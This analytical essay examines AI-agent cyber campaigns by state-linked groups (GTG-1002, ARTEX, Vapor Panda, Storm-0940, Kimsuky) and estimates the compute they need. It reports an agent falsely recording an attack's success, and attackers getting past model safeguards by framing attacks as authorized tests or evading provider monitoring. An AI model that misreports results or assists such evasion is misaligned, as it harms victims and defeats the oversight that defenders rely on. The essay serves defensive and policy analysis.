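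Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar is compatible with Anthropic's account, which says the group used common tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that independent analysts saw the novelty in the coordination and volume of the attacks. The complaint about transparency is harder to answer, because Anthropic is still the only source for the figure of 80% to 90% and for most of the attribution. But in its 2026 report, which does include indicators for several other groups, Anthropic found criminals, activists and state hackers working in the same way. Outside researchers have since found similar operations by examining attackers' own servers. Their findings cannot confirm the details of GTG-1002, but they make Anthropic's account of it much harder to dismiss as marketing.

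Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers, who have access to private models of their own, would use an American one whose maker was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. This seems unlikely, because the group disguised its purpose, collected intelligence and apparently handed over its access for longer operations, and publicity would endanger all of this. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was a very good tool and that losing some accounts did the group little harm.

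### Chinese reasoning, American execution

Saade had said that a state hacker would do better to build something in-house. By June 2026, some operators had partly done so. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes an unprotected directory that the company's researchers found by following servers linked to known malware. It held 2,431 files, including stolen source code, attack scripts and notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two Taiwanese companies. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. In the United States, the researchers found only scanning and unfinished copies of two local-government websites. The researchers consider the activity consistent with hackers based in China, but do not name a group.

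In the logs from June 8 to 12, DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, planned the attacks and wrote scripts, while Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the work. Claude Code is a harness rather than a model, and a user can connect it to another company's model. It is unclear from the published evidence whether these operators ever called a Claude model. If they did not, the American contribution was software rather than compute, Anthropic probably saw little or nothing of the attack, and closing a Claude account would not have stopped it.

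The Chinese half exposed more, but to different people. Whoever ran DeepSeek could see most of the operation, because the result of each command goes back to the model. If the operators used DeepSeek's own service, the record went to a Chinese company with little reason to warn victims in Taiwan. If they ran a downloaded copy on their own chips, no company had a record.

A second investigation by Hunt.io, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), found a more flexible setup in which the operator's control program, SecFlow, could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen without other changes. One of its settings ran a DeepSeek model through software written for Claude. Claude requests went through a private relay, so Anthropic could have read their content but would have seen the relay's address instead of the operator's. If Anthropic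 had closed the account, the operator could have continued with another model.

The targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and Indonesia's foreign ministry, but the most serious break-in was at a district government in Beijing, where the operator copied staff accounts and health records. That break-in makes it doubtful that the operator was working for the Chinese state. The files also provide independent evidence of the invented findings that Anthropic had described. One agent wrongly recorded that an attack had succeeded. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the program kept assigning work based on the false record.

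In both cases, investigators succeeded because the operators left their own servers open. Hunt.io ran the search that led to the first directory on June 10 and notified the victims on July 6. Defenders cannot count on such carelessness. Some operators have also moved further from American services. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one who ran attacks mainly with DeepSeek and used Claude Code only for limited testing.

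### A great power as a tenant

The chips that ran GTG-1002's attack count toward *c*, the defending coalition's share of compute, rather than the attacker's. China's own 10% of the world's compute played no known part. The group could use only as much compute as its accounts allowed, and Anthropic could cut that to zero. For this one operation, a state with over a million H100-equivalents was in much the same position as the lone hostile agent in the compute-majority argument.

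The size of the American majority in compute had little to do with this result. The coalition's other chips did nothing to stop the campaign before Anthropic noticed it. Afterward, Anthropic had the advantage because it owned the service, so it had the logs and could close the accounts. An American lead of two to one would have worked as well as seven to one if the attackers had still chosen an American model.

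Whether they do depends partly on how much better the American models are. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, in which AI agents tried to take over a simulated company network. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than the test suggests. A group that can tolerate failing nine times in ten may already prefer the weaker model, because using it keeps the group's logs away from an American company.

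## Chinese state hackers on Chinese models: the 2026 ARTEX campaigns

In 2026, hackers linked to the Chinese state began running large campaigns mainly on Chinese models. The best-documented of these used ARTEX, a free program that anyone can download and connect to a model of their choice. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's requests and close its accounts, but no American company has that control over a group that uses DeepSeek.

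### Warnings from Taiwan

In early July 2026, before ARTEX was public, intruders spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks using up to eight AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the findings of Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated. The agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The operators had built their control program from two open-source programs, and got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorized test.

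Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. Dream suspected hackers linked to China but could not determine which model they had used, so the case may or may not belong with the attacks that used Chinese models.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups, reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Its chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails."

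The doubling measures effort, and the damage may have grown much less. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had already counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, and nearly all such attempts fail. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often. But TeamT5's finding fits the similar growth in attacks that other companies saw around the world that autumn.

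### A free tool for any model

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 26. The Wall Street Journal identified the engineer as Li Puhua. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands.

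The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 13, 2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models. Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. According to the FBI, this is because they are capable enough, cost little, and show no visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing.

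Attackers were using ARTEX by August. On October 8, Li announced that the project would become closed source and said it was meant for learning and authorized testing. By then it was too late to withdraw the tool. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified copies, and that a paid edition is for sale.

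In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX installations whose control pages were open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427, based on web data collected between June 1 and November 24. About 90% of these first appeared after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. The later count covers nearly six months and includes installations that have since disappeared, and many installations surely belong to legitimate testers.

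### Storm-0940 and the backup service

*AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (Microsoft, 2026) is about a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had begun using ARTEX by September to attack hundreds of organizations in government, defense, energy, semiconductors and many other fields.

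Over four days ending on October 14, Storm-0940 tried and failed to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organizations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other companies' computers. The agents could sign in to customers' own Microsoft 365 systems using stolen credentials for ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which needs wide access to customers' data to copy it.

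The number of victims is uncertain. ARTEX reached more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Microsoft has not said how many ARTEX compromised, and a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data. One version of the FBI alert says that the attack "enabled access" to these systems, while the version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which is the safer wording. The attack still did damage. Microsoft found further activity by the intruders in multiple customers' systems, and ConnectWise shut down several services on October 17 and began restoring them four days later.

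Microsoft says that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Several times, the group went from choosing a target to having such access in less than three hours.

In the guessing campaign, nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, meaning an automatic rule had already blocked the account. Such a rule uses almost no compute, so the exchange ratio *k* was close to zero. At ConnectWise, the agents had working credentials for a service that customers had chosen to trust, and more compute would have helped defenders only if they had used it to monitor that service for abnormal behavior. Neither Kapko nor Greig reports which model the agents ran on.

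### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-based espionage group that the company has followed since 2021. Starting on October 17, Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the campaign mostly used DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

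The targets suit a state's interests. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organizations in fields such as semiconductors, defense and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of the more than 200 organizations, where it installed a backdoor, but there may be other intrusions that CrowdStrike has no evidence of.

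A human operator chose the targets and set the goals. A main agent then divided the work among planning agents and worker agents, which kept a shared record of what they had learned and tried another route when one failed. The operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The arrangement is much like GTG-1002's, but the operator did not have to build the control program, the task that Anthropic's Jacob Klein had considered the hardest part of that campaign. CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI before, and thinks that ARTEX let a small team pursue far more targets than it could have by hand.

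The operator also gave the agents information they could not have worked out themselves. For an attack on a Greek government body, this included keys that the victim had probably never replaced, from a file dated 2022, and another key that the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak. An espionage service that has been stealing data for years has a store of such material. Counting an attacker's chips does not capture this advantage, and a newly escaped AI would start without it.

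Other attackers divide the work similarly. Zorz describes a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by Chinese-speaking operators using a different tool, CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand, explored for about a day and waited two weeks. After installing the agent, they needed only three to four days to take over the accounts that controlled the whole network. On December 5, the FBI warned more broadly about such tools and said that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

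### What one intrusion costs

In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), or roughly a billion words. The total is so high partly because an agent typically rereads much of its record before each step.

Model companies charge per million tokens, so reading 1.4 billion tokens would cost $140 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million, or $1,400 at an assumed $1. With one of DeepSeek's cheap models, the cost was probably closer to $140, especially since providers often give discounts for text that a model has already read. The text that the planners wrote and all the other agents' work would add to the bill.

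Tests by two governments also suggest low costs. The Dutch national cybersecurity center used ARTEX in a laboratory to take over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its British counterpart reported in March that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model could complete the attack at the time.

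The same tokens can be turned into chips. Suppose the model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so reading a token takes about 80 billion operations, and

1.4 × 10⁹ tokens × 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would need a little over three days for this computation. If Vapor Panda had used as much compute on each of 200 targets over 11 days, it would have needed about 60 H100s running continuously. This estimate omits the worker agents, the writing and other computation. If including them raised the total tenfold, the campaign would have needed about 600 H100s.

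China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 600 is 0.03% of its stock. One percent of the American stock was about 144,000. If the United States had been using that much for defense, *R* would have been 240, more than twice the ratio in the example of the lone hostile agent. Vapor Panda still got into nine organizations. Either *k* was higher than 240 for those nine, or the defensive compute was not where they needed it. The second explanation is more likely, because a chip used to defend one company's network doesn't protect a foreign ministry on another continent.

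So compute did not limit this campaign in practice. China could run thirty operations of the same size at once without raising *a* even to 1%. The number of skilled operators, the supply of stolen keys and the condition of the targets' defenses probably mattered much more. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic's Logan Graham argued for using export controls against such attacks. The small amount of compute needed here weakens that argument. Controls cannot plausibly keep 600 chips from a Chinese intelligence service, though they might slow the training of better Chinese models, which takes far more chips than an intrusion does.

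### The breaches at US agencies

On December 4, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several government agencies. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were "quite confident" about one case, which involved an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze publicly available information. Some officials and outside experts thought the same hackers had probably also breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

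The importance of the breaches is still unclear. Officials told the newspaper that AI had most likely allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the newspaper research based on a server that the hackers apparently rented. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, said of China's security services that "they're often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

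If the officials are right, people using a free tool that mostly attacks known, unrepaired flaws stole data from or gained access to the agencies of the country with 72% of the world's AI compute. This challenges the compute-majority argument more than a breach of a small company would, because the agencies had money, staff and government authority. But nobody has published how long the intruders stayed or what they took, so the breaches may turn out to be minor.

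### Defending without the provider's help

Lee notes that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their models. If the attackers use DeepSeek's own service, defenders outside China can therefore expect no logs, bans or warnings. The company or the Chinese government could still cut off a hacker who uses the service, and might do so after an attack on Chinese victims. Neither could cut off attackers who run a downloaded copy, because they don't need an account.

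Vapor Panda may still have relied on a foreign provider. CrowdStrike believes the group paid for its second model by subscription, so that model's maker may have a partial record of the campaign, perhaps without knowing it.

Defenders made up for some of the missing evidence with data from other sources. Microsoft hosted the email and files of ConnectWise's customers, so it could see sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 of them. It recognized Storm-0940 by comparing network addresses from ConnectWise with those in its own investigations. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. Both are large American companies that could see many victims at once because they hosted or guarded them. This advantage of the defending coalition comes from market share in business software and security rather than from AI chips.

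Seeing an attack from the victims' side does not give defenders a way to stop the agents carrying it out. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002's use of Claude with almost no effect on anyone else. ConnectWise had to shut down its own service, which left its customers without their backups for days, and the agents could still attack someone else.

Agents are also conspicuous, which helps defenders. In a later article, Greig reports that Microsoft advises looking for ARTEX's behavior, because attackers can easily change their addresses but the tool still sends a great variety of requests in a very short time. By default, it does not hide its activity. Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive hacking company Twenty, thinks its users are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth". But defenders still have to respond in time, and the FBI warns that ARTEX may reach its goal before they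 can coordinate a response. A three-hour intrusion on a Saturday, for example, would probably succeed at any organization that waits until Monday to read its alerts. Amazon executives also told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces.

### What attackers give up by using a weaker model

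Hackers who avoid American providers have to use a less capable model. The best measurement of this gap is the July 2026 assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that test, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski give further results from the assessment and describe a second test.

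The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 typically stalled at step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

An attacker can partly make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.1 of success, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With *p* = 0.65, three are enough. The weaker model therefore needs about seven times as many attempts, which is a small burden when an attempt costs tens or hundreds of dollars. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but whatever blocks an agent on one network is likely to block it again the next day, and repeated failures alert the victim. It makes more sense to spread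 the attempts over many targets, as Vapor Panda did. The 10% rate is also very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

The second test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. More attempts would not help much with a task that a model fails every time.

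Attackers who use an open model are thus only slightly less effective against neglected systems, but much less effective against well-maintained ones. The comparison somewhat overstates this disadvantage, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Attackers do not seem to mind the gap very much. ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, though ARTEX also works with Kimi and American models. For guessing passwords, exploiting known flaws and using old keys, the cheapest models were apparently good enough. The gap would matter more if defenders used the strongest models to find and repair flaws first, and if thousands of organizations installed the repairs. Attackers with weaker models would then run out of easy targets.

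### How far to trust these accounts

Nothing in these campaigns required a new technique, and some of the work did not require AI. Lee points out that Chinese contractors had built an industrial scanning system years before anyone used an AI agent for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI makes it easier to exploit existing gaps but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound." The ConnectWise case is a partial exception, because a customer with sound practices could still have been exposed through a supplier. Otherwise the evidence supports their argument, which is good news for organizations that keep their systems patched but not much comfort for whole countries, since a state can search all of a country's networks for the poorly maintained ones.

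The picture is also incomplete because the known cases come disproportionately from careless operators. ARTEX users left thousands of control pages exposed, and *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers found security flaws in the program itself. Someone also put a backdoor into a ready-made copy that people downloaded about 9,000 times. Such mistakes give investigators a way in. More disciplined groups could be doing the same work undetected, perhaps with better results than nine confirmed intrusions in 200.

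Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. The FBI alert is less independent than it looks, because most of its details about particular cases come from those same companies. ConnectWise closed its services, Taiwan's ministry acknowledged the July intrusion, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local organizations. This outside evidence confirms that the attacks happened, but not how much of the work the agents did or whether the attacks would have been impossible without them.

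The evidence is weakest on who was behind the attacks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used the tool, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes one of the six, Storm-3358, as financially motivated. When states and criminals all use the same free program, finding it on a network does little to identify who put it there. Working hours helped Anthropic place GTG-1002 in China, but they may become a less useful clue because agents can work through nights and holidays. The targeting of foreign ministries and defense companies, the instructions in Chinese and the overlap with known infrastructure are good evidence that Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 work for the Chinese state or in its interest. Attribution is less certain for the FBI and Agriculture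 Department breaches.

If some of these attributions are wrong, the compute estimate is more worrying. A state could easily get 600 chips, but a criminal group with a few million dollars could rent them too.

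## Sanctioned states with few chips: North Korea, Russia and Iran

The United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI compute. North Korea, Russia and Iran share the other 18%, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. Sanctions and export controls keep all three from legally buying advanced American chips. North Korea has still done damage with its tiny share of the world's compute. Its hackers took 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs.

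### North Korea's chips

There is little public evidence about North Korea's AI chips, and the only hardware it identifies is modest. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #11* (2026) refers to the country's "apparent lack of ability to acquire advanced AI chips." Particle.news' *North Korea Using Sanctioned NVIDIA GPUs to Accelerate AI for Cyber Operations* summarizes a November 2025 report by a South Korean institute on North Korean research into face recognition, object tracking and voice synthesis. The North Korean researchers used an Nvidia gaming card that the summary calls the RTX 2700. Nvidia makes no such card, so this is probably the RTX 2070 from 2018, which has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100.

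North Korea may be getting better chips from China. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) relies on one unnamed source in China, who said that trading companies were shipping the equipment. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) says only that illegal imports of advanced graphics cards are possible. Nobody has shown that smugglers have passed on chips they brought into China, but if they passed on just one in a thousand, North Korea would have about 660 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China. That is more than the high estimate for Vapor Panda's campaign.

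Russia could also help North Korea. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* notes that the agreement the two countries signed in June 2024 commits them to cooperate on AI. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since provided any chips or access to its data centers.

### The models on Kimsuky's server

The best evidence about which AI tools North Korean hackers use comes from a server used by Kimsuky, a group that works for North Korea's military intelligence agency. Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of the server in August 2026. The operators had installed three free programs for running language models on their own machine. They had set up one to answer questions about a collection of documents, which would help a group that steals more files than its staff can read. They had also collected speech recognition software, which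 could transcribe stolen recordings, and components for building AI agents.

Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained a model. It found beginners' tutorials saved from Korean-language blogs, and concluded that the group was still learning how to add existing AI to its tools. The report does not identify the models or the chips. All three programs can run small models on an ordinary computer, so finding them does not show that the group had any AI chips.

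The group also still used American services. The logs show an operator writing a question in Korean, translating it with Google Translate and pasting the English into ChatGPT. Other logs show work in Cursor, an American AI code editor.

In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 interprets the use of local models as a response to American companies banning thousands of North Korean accounts and publishing what the users were doing. The writer warns that Genians is the only source for the finding and calls the change an adaptation rather than a breakthrough. The motive is plausible, but an operator mainly worried about surveillance would probably not have kept using ChatGPT. The group may have been trying everything available.

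AI has increased Kimsuky's output. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* examines files from attacks in mid-August 2026, including 29 documents meant to look harmless to the victim, of which only 11 were distinct. Some carried the mark of opencode, an AI coding agent. The group wasn't checking its work very carefully, and some documents still contained the phrase "(temporary value)" where nobody had filled in a figure. The topics had widened from diplomacy and security to insurance, loans and card payments, so the group could now approach many more kinds of victims.

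North Korea has at least tried to organize this effort. According to cyberwarrior76, the security company DTEX and Daily NK both reported that a government AI laboratory, Research Center 227, opened in Pyongyang in March 2025 with about ninety specialists. No public evidence connects it to any particular attack.

### How many chips a few hundred agents need

Downloadable models matter most to sanctioned states with few chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and by a rough calculation they require little hardware.

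Suppose that 300 agents work at the same time. As in the estimate for Vapor Panda, the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, and therefore about 80 billion operations. Each agent takes one step every 20 seconds. In each step it reads 50,000 tokens of instructions and earlier results, and writes 500. Together, the agents read

300 × 50,000 / 20 = 750,000 tokens per second

This takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An H100 running at 40% of its full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴, so reading requires 150 H100s. The agents also write 7,500 tokens a second. Writing is slower because the model produces its tokens one after another, and the chip fetches parameters from memory each time. If each chip writes 500 tokens a second across all the agents it serves, writing requires another 15 H100s, for a total of 165.

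Most of this reading is repetition, which good software can avoid by saving its work on text the model has already processed. If each step adds only 2,000 new tokens, the reading takes 6 chips instead of 150, and the total falls to 21. Memory requirements keep it from falling much further, because a model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills nine H100s, and the saved work needs room too. A few hundred agents therefore need roughly 20 to 200 H100s. A smaller model or slower agents would reduce the number, and older chips would increase it.

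Training the same model is a much larger job. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so for 15 trillion tokens

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer would need about 1,700 H100s to train the model in two months, and would also have to pay for failed experiments, data and skilled staff. The 165 chips that run the agents would take about 21 months to do the same training. A state that downloads the finished model gets the benefit of this work for free. The compute ratio *R* omits this benefit because it counts only the chips used during the attack.

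A cluster of 165 H100s would cost about $6.6 million, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. It would draw roughly 200 kilowatts and fit in one large room. Satellite images of cooling equipment helped researchers measure Huawei's Horinger site, but they would not reveal a cluster this small. So the absence of any known AI data center in North Korea is only weak evidence that its hackers lack the chips to run a few hundred agents.

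If the United States used 1% of its compute for defense, *R* against such a cluster would be about 870. If the compute-majority argument is right, defense should then be easy.

### Remote workers with AI personas

AI has made the clearest difference to North Korea's least skilled operators. The country sends thousands of people into remote IT jobs under false identities, and their wages go to the government. As cyberwarrior76 recounts, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers were using Claude to invent careers, pass technical tests and then do the work, at companies including some in the Fortune 500. Some of the workers could not write basic code or professional English without it. The security company Expel described another group of operators who could not write code without AI and took about $12 million in three months.

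CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) calls one of the groups behind this scheme Famous Chollima. The group used AI-enhanced personas and American front companies to get hired, and CrowdStrike attributes 47% of all state-sponsored interactive intrusions into technology firms to it. In an interactive intrusion, a person works directly inside the network, as a fraudulent employee does every day. The report also attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted" intrusions to China. The two figures use different measures, so they do not show which country is the bigger threat. A share of intrusions is also a poor measure of damage, since many of these workers apparently want to keep their salaries.

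The scheme needs almost no compute, because one worker needs only one assistant. But American companies have more influence over it than over a hacker with a downloaded model. A worker who can't write code needs a good model every working day, and losing an account during a job interview or an urgent repair could expose the fraud. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts tied to the workers. This probably hinders the fraud more than it prevents it, because the workers can open new accounts or switch to Chinese models.

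### Cryptocurrency theft

TRM Labs attributes 100 cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 to North Korea, worth about $12.8 billion in total. Five of them account for $9.1 billion. The table's 2026 figures come from TRM Labs, including a half-year total reported in RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. The 2025 total comes from cyberwarrior76, and the figure for Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, comes from the FBI.

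| Theft or period | Amount stolen |
|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| All of 2025, including Bybit | $2.02 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million |
| Binance, October 29, 2026 | $6.36 billion |
| All of 2026 to October 30, including Binance | $7.4 billion |

Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half the 2025 total. The success or failure of one theft can reverse the trend, so the annual totals cannot show whether AI has made the hackers more effective.

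Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, estimates that North Korea accounted for 89% of losses from such hacks in 2026, up from 15% in 2021. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) reports that the average loss per attack rose from about $51 million to $186 million over the same period. Lee also calculates that the Binance theft equals 22% of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product.

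The FBI attributes both the Bybit and Binance thefts to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation about Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the exchange's own report, which says the attackers spent five months deceiving its engineers. Binance noticed the first infected computer in June and replaced it, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they approached another engineer who was looking for a new job and put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. In October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets. They moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes.

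So the only AI that Binance's report describes as involved in the attack belonged to the victim. The chips that ran it would count toward *c*, on the defenders' side.

Investigators suspect that the hackers also used AI of their own. In April 2026, TRM Labs wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about this. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that, after the Binance theft, a TRM investigator told Bloomberg that the group's recent techniques pointed to extensive use of AI. Neither statement came with published evidence such as logs or transcripts. The laundering was certainly automated. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the stolen funds passed through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. But the tracing company Elliptic thought that an ordinary program under human supervision,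 which needs no AI chips, was more likely than an AI agent.

The Bybit theft is a useful comparison because TraderTraitor carried it out before AI agents were running any known intrusions. EconoTimes, again citing Bloomberg, reports that experts think the group may have only about a dozen members. The group can draw on a national system that selects mathematically gifted students and trains them for three to five years. An expert quoted by Lee said that "sometimes you only need to compromise one person with the right access," and the group can spend months on one victim.

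Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If so, it stopped 98% of known attempts and still lost $6.36 billion. With more compute for AI monitoring, it might have caught the misuse of the internal tool during the nine days before the theft, but the extra compute could not have helped much once the money was moving.

After that, the power to freeze assets mattered more. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can block stolen coins, and by November 3 they and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. TRM Labs found that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. If North Korea could find a seller, that money would pay for more than 300 clusters of 165 H100s each.

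### Russia

Russia has more compute than North Korea, and its companies have trained their own language models. In 2021, before Russia lost legal access to advanced chips, the internet company Yandex announced three supercomputers with nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. They could run about 2,000 agents, under whichever of the two estimates above assumes less efficient use of chips.

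Russia has since imported more through third countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within a few months. That model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000. Russia also buys Chinese chips, but no reliable public figure exists for its total stock of AI chips. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably far too high an estimate, would have been only 0.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

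Russian state hackers do not necessarily use any of this. The military intelligence group that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in 2024 was using an American model. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face and ran the commands that came back. CERT-UA linked the malware to a Russian military intelligence group with moderate confidence. If it was right, Russian hackers were attacking Ukraine with a Chinese model through an American company's service, and needed no AI chips of their own.

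AI seems to have changed Russia's known operations less than China's. Google reported in January 2025 that Russian state groups made little use of its Gemini models, and suggested they might be avoiding Western services whose operators could monitor them. If so, they may be using Russian or downloaded models. It is not publicly known how often they do, or whether they have run anything as large as the ARTEX campaigns. The ransomware groups that Russia tolerates add to the threat, but they choose their own tools.

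### Iran

Iran's domestic supply of AI chips is even less certain, with no reliable public estimate of what it gets through smuggling or from China and Russia. Its hackers have depended heavily on American AI services, which have made their ordinary work faster. In the same January 2025 report, Google found that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other country's state hackers did, for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. OpenAI and Microsoft had found similar uses a year earlier.

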